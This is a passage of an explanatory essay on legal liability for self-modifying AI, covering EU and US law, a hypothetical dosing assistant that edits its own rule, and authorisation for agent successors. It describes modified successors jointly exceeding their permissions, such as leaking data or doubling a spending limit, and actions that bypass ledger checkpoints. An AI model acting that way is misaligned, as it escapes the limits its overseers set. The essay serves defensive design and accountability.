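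Most people do not seem to excuse developers when an AI acts on its own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants held the human user less responsible. These results describe how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should.

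### The EU's new product liability law

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive that it replaces continues to cover earlier products.

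The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defects in that software.

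#### Changes after sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications, provided these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates.

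Courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this causes. The maker of Matthias's lift therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift had changed itself. The executive would still get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child, who could claim for the injury.

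Some uncertainty remains because the directive defines control partly through modifications that the manufacturer makes or allows a third party to make, and a system that edits itself is neither the manufacturer nor a third party. According to the preamble, manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise through machine learning under their control, but a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and no court has yet applied this one.

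A substantial modification makes a product legally new and restarts the ten-year limit on claims, even if the modification results from an AI system's continuous learning. A system sold before December 2026 might therefore come under the new directive if it later changes itself substantially. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability.

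#### Evidence that only the company has

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include new documents that the company has to compile from existing records. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and can protect the company's trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to be able to keep logs. Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both, depending on which the claimant shows to be likely.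 The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help a patient less if the company never kept the records. The company must disclose only the evidence it has, so if it overwrote its old versions, it may not be withholding anything. The presumption for missing logs applies only where a law requires logging, and the AI Act's logging duty will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. A company without records will also find it harder to rebut a presumption.

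Manufacturers have another defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a manufacturer could hardly use the defence for a bad edit that a standard test would have caught. Member states may restrict the defence.

The directive gives little protection to people harmed by a system during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about such cases. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading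 centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

#### The United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over alleged defects in the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk through a reasonable alternative design, so part of Matthias's question about what the maker could foresee applies there.

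American courts give claimants wide access to a company's documents. But when a company fails to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit, a federal court can presume that they were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Patients may face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many claims under state law.

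### A dosing rule that changed itself

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital in the EU buys a new AI assistant that recommends doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The manufacturer has included a feature that lets the assistant edit its own rules, and the hospital's chief pharmacist switches this feature on. The original rule reduces the dose for patients whose kidney function is below 60 on a standard scale. On 1 March, the assistant detects that many of these patients are getting too little of the drug and lowers the threshold to 40.

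An automatic gate calculates what both rules would have done for 200 past patients. The edit affects only the 20 with kidney function between 40 and 60. Under the old rule, eight of them would have had the right amount of the drug in their blood and 12 too little. Under the new one, 15 would have had the right amount and five too much. The gate accepts the edit because it produces seven more correct results. Three weeks later, a patient with a kidney function of 45 receives full doses and loses part of her hearing.

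If the hospital and the manufacturer have kept complete records, and the assistant could not alter them, investigators can establish most of what happened. The gate's scoring rule treated too much of the drug as no worse than too little, so whoever wrote that rule has the most to explain. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The hospital may also be liable under national law if its staff were careless, but this does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

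| Question | Records that answer it | What changes if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule set the dose? | The hash of the rule in force, logged with each dose, and a copy of every past rule | Investigators cannot tell whether the edit, a mistyped test result or a doctor's decision caused the overdose; the patient may need a presumption to win |
| Who approved the rule? | The gate's signed decision, and a document in which a named person allowed the gate to approve dosing changes | The manufacturer and the hospital can each say that the other allowed automatic approval |
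| What did the test check? | The 200 cases, the scoring rule and the results for both rules | Nobody can tell a badly designed gate from a sound one that missed an unusual case |
| Who could have stopped it? | A list of people able to suspend the assistant, the duty roster and a log of the warnings each person received | The doctor who signed the prescription may take the blame, even if she could not have known that the rule had changed |

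Suppose the laboratory had reported two high gentamicin levels on 9 March. If the duty pharmacist received the reports and could have suspended the assistant, she would have to explain why she did not. If she did not have permission to suspend it, whoever set the permissions would have to explain why nobody on duty had it.

The assistant's good test results do not relieve the doctor of responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that professional duties in fields such as medicine do not pass to an automated system that scores well on benchmarks, because benchmarks do not represent the rare events it will meet in use. But the doctor can exercise her own judgement only if the screen shows that the rule is new.

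The records also matter for other patients. If ten patients a week have kidney function between 40 and 60, about 30 received full doses during those three weeks. At the rate found in the gate's test, seven or eight of them had too much of the drug. The hospital can find and examine them quickly if it logged which rule set each dose.

### Why a new version should not inherit permission

The chief pharmacist gave the assistant permission to recommend doses after examining its original rule. From 1 March, a different version was using that permission. If permission passes automatically to each new version, she authorises versions she has never seen, based on evidence about one that is no longer in use.

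Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show that an agent's modified successors can together do more than anyone authorised, even if each stays within its own permissions. Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 units of money and produces two modified successors. Each passes its checks and inherits the limit, so together they can spend 200. Similarly, if one successor can read sensitive data and the other can send messages outside the company, they can jointly leak the data, although nobody authorised either to do so.

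In the October 2026 proposal, a ledger outside the agents' control treats every version as a new holder of authority. If the original agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, its two successors must share the remaining 70. When one version replaces another, the ledger activates the new one and shuts out the old one in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both with access. If people withdraw an ancestor's authority, its descendants lose whatever depended on it, even if they were offline at the time. An agent that returns to an earlier version does not recover spent money or withdrawn permissions. A new version cannot approve itself, because the evidence for it must come from a source it does not control.

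Zhu and Wang tested the design on 32 authorisation decisions, each in two implementations, and all 64 results were as intended. They also tried it with one edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests show that the rules work on the chosen cases, but the ledger provides no check on whether an edit is wise. It also controls only actions that pass through its checkpoints. If the dosing assistant can reach the hospital's prescribing system by another route, the permissions set in the ledger do not restrict it.

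The case for letting an agent keep its permissions after a small edit is weaker than the case for letting a doctor keep her licence after she reads a new paper. Colleagues can ask the doctor what she now believes and why, and she cannot split into two doctors. Baum and colleagues point out that this kind of delegation relies on a shared understanding that people can check in conversation, which they cannot reliably do with an AI agent. The hospital could still avoid fully reviewing every edit by letting new versions recommend only doses that the old rule would also have allowed. The edit of 1 March would then have had no effect until a person approved the higher doses.

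### Can people review every change?

The hospital could require a pharmacist to approve every edit. If the assistant made 200 edits a day, a pharmacist who did nothing else for eight hours would have 2.4 minutes for each. The record would name a pharmacist for every edit, but that pharmacist would have little of the knowledge and control that make blame fair.

Research on similar tasks suggests that such reviews would be poor. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen described about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases. The figure does not prove that speed caused the difference, because the faster reviewers may have been reading simpler code and Cohen's employer sold code review software.

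People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If pharmacists missed dangerous edits at that higher rate, and one edit in 100 were dangerous, they would approve three dangerous edits for every thousand they reviewed. Reading a dosing rule is a different task from searching an image, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.

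Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the software's safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But if most of a self-modifying system's edits are harmless too, pharmacists may learn to approve them just as routinely.

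None of these studies tested people reviewing an AI agent's edits to itself, but they give reason to doubt that a signature shows careful review. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A pharmacist with 2.4 minutes per edit would be in that position.

For the pharmacist's approval to mean more, she needs enough time, the test results, and the power to reject an edit without having to justify the delay. If she needs half an hour for each dosing edit, she can review at most 16 in an eight-hour day. The hospital would have to limit the assistant to that pace or let some edits take effect with only the gate's approval. The person who authorised the gate should answer for those edits, and the records should name that person before the first one takes effect.
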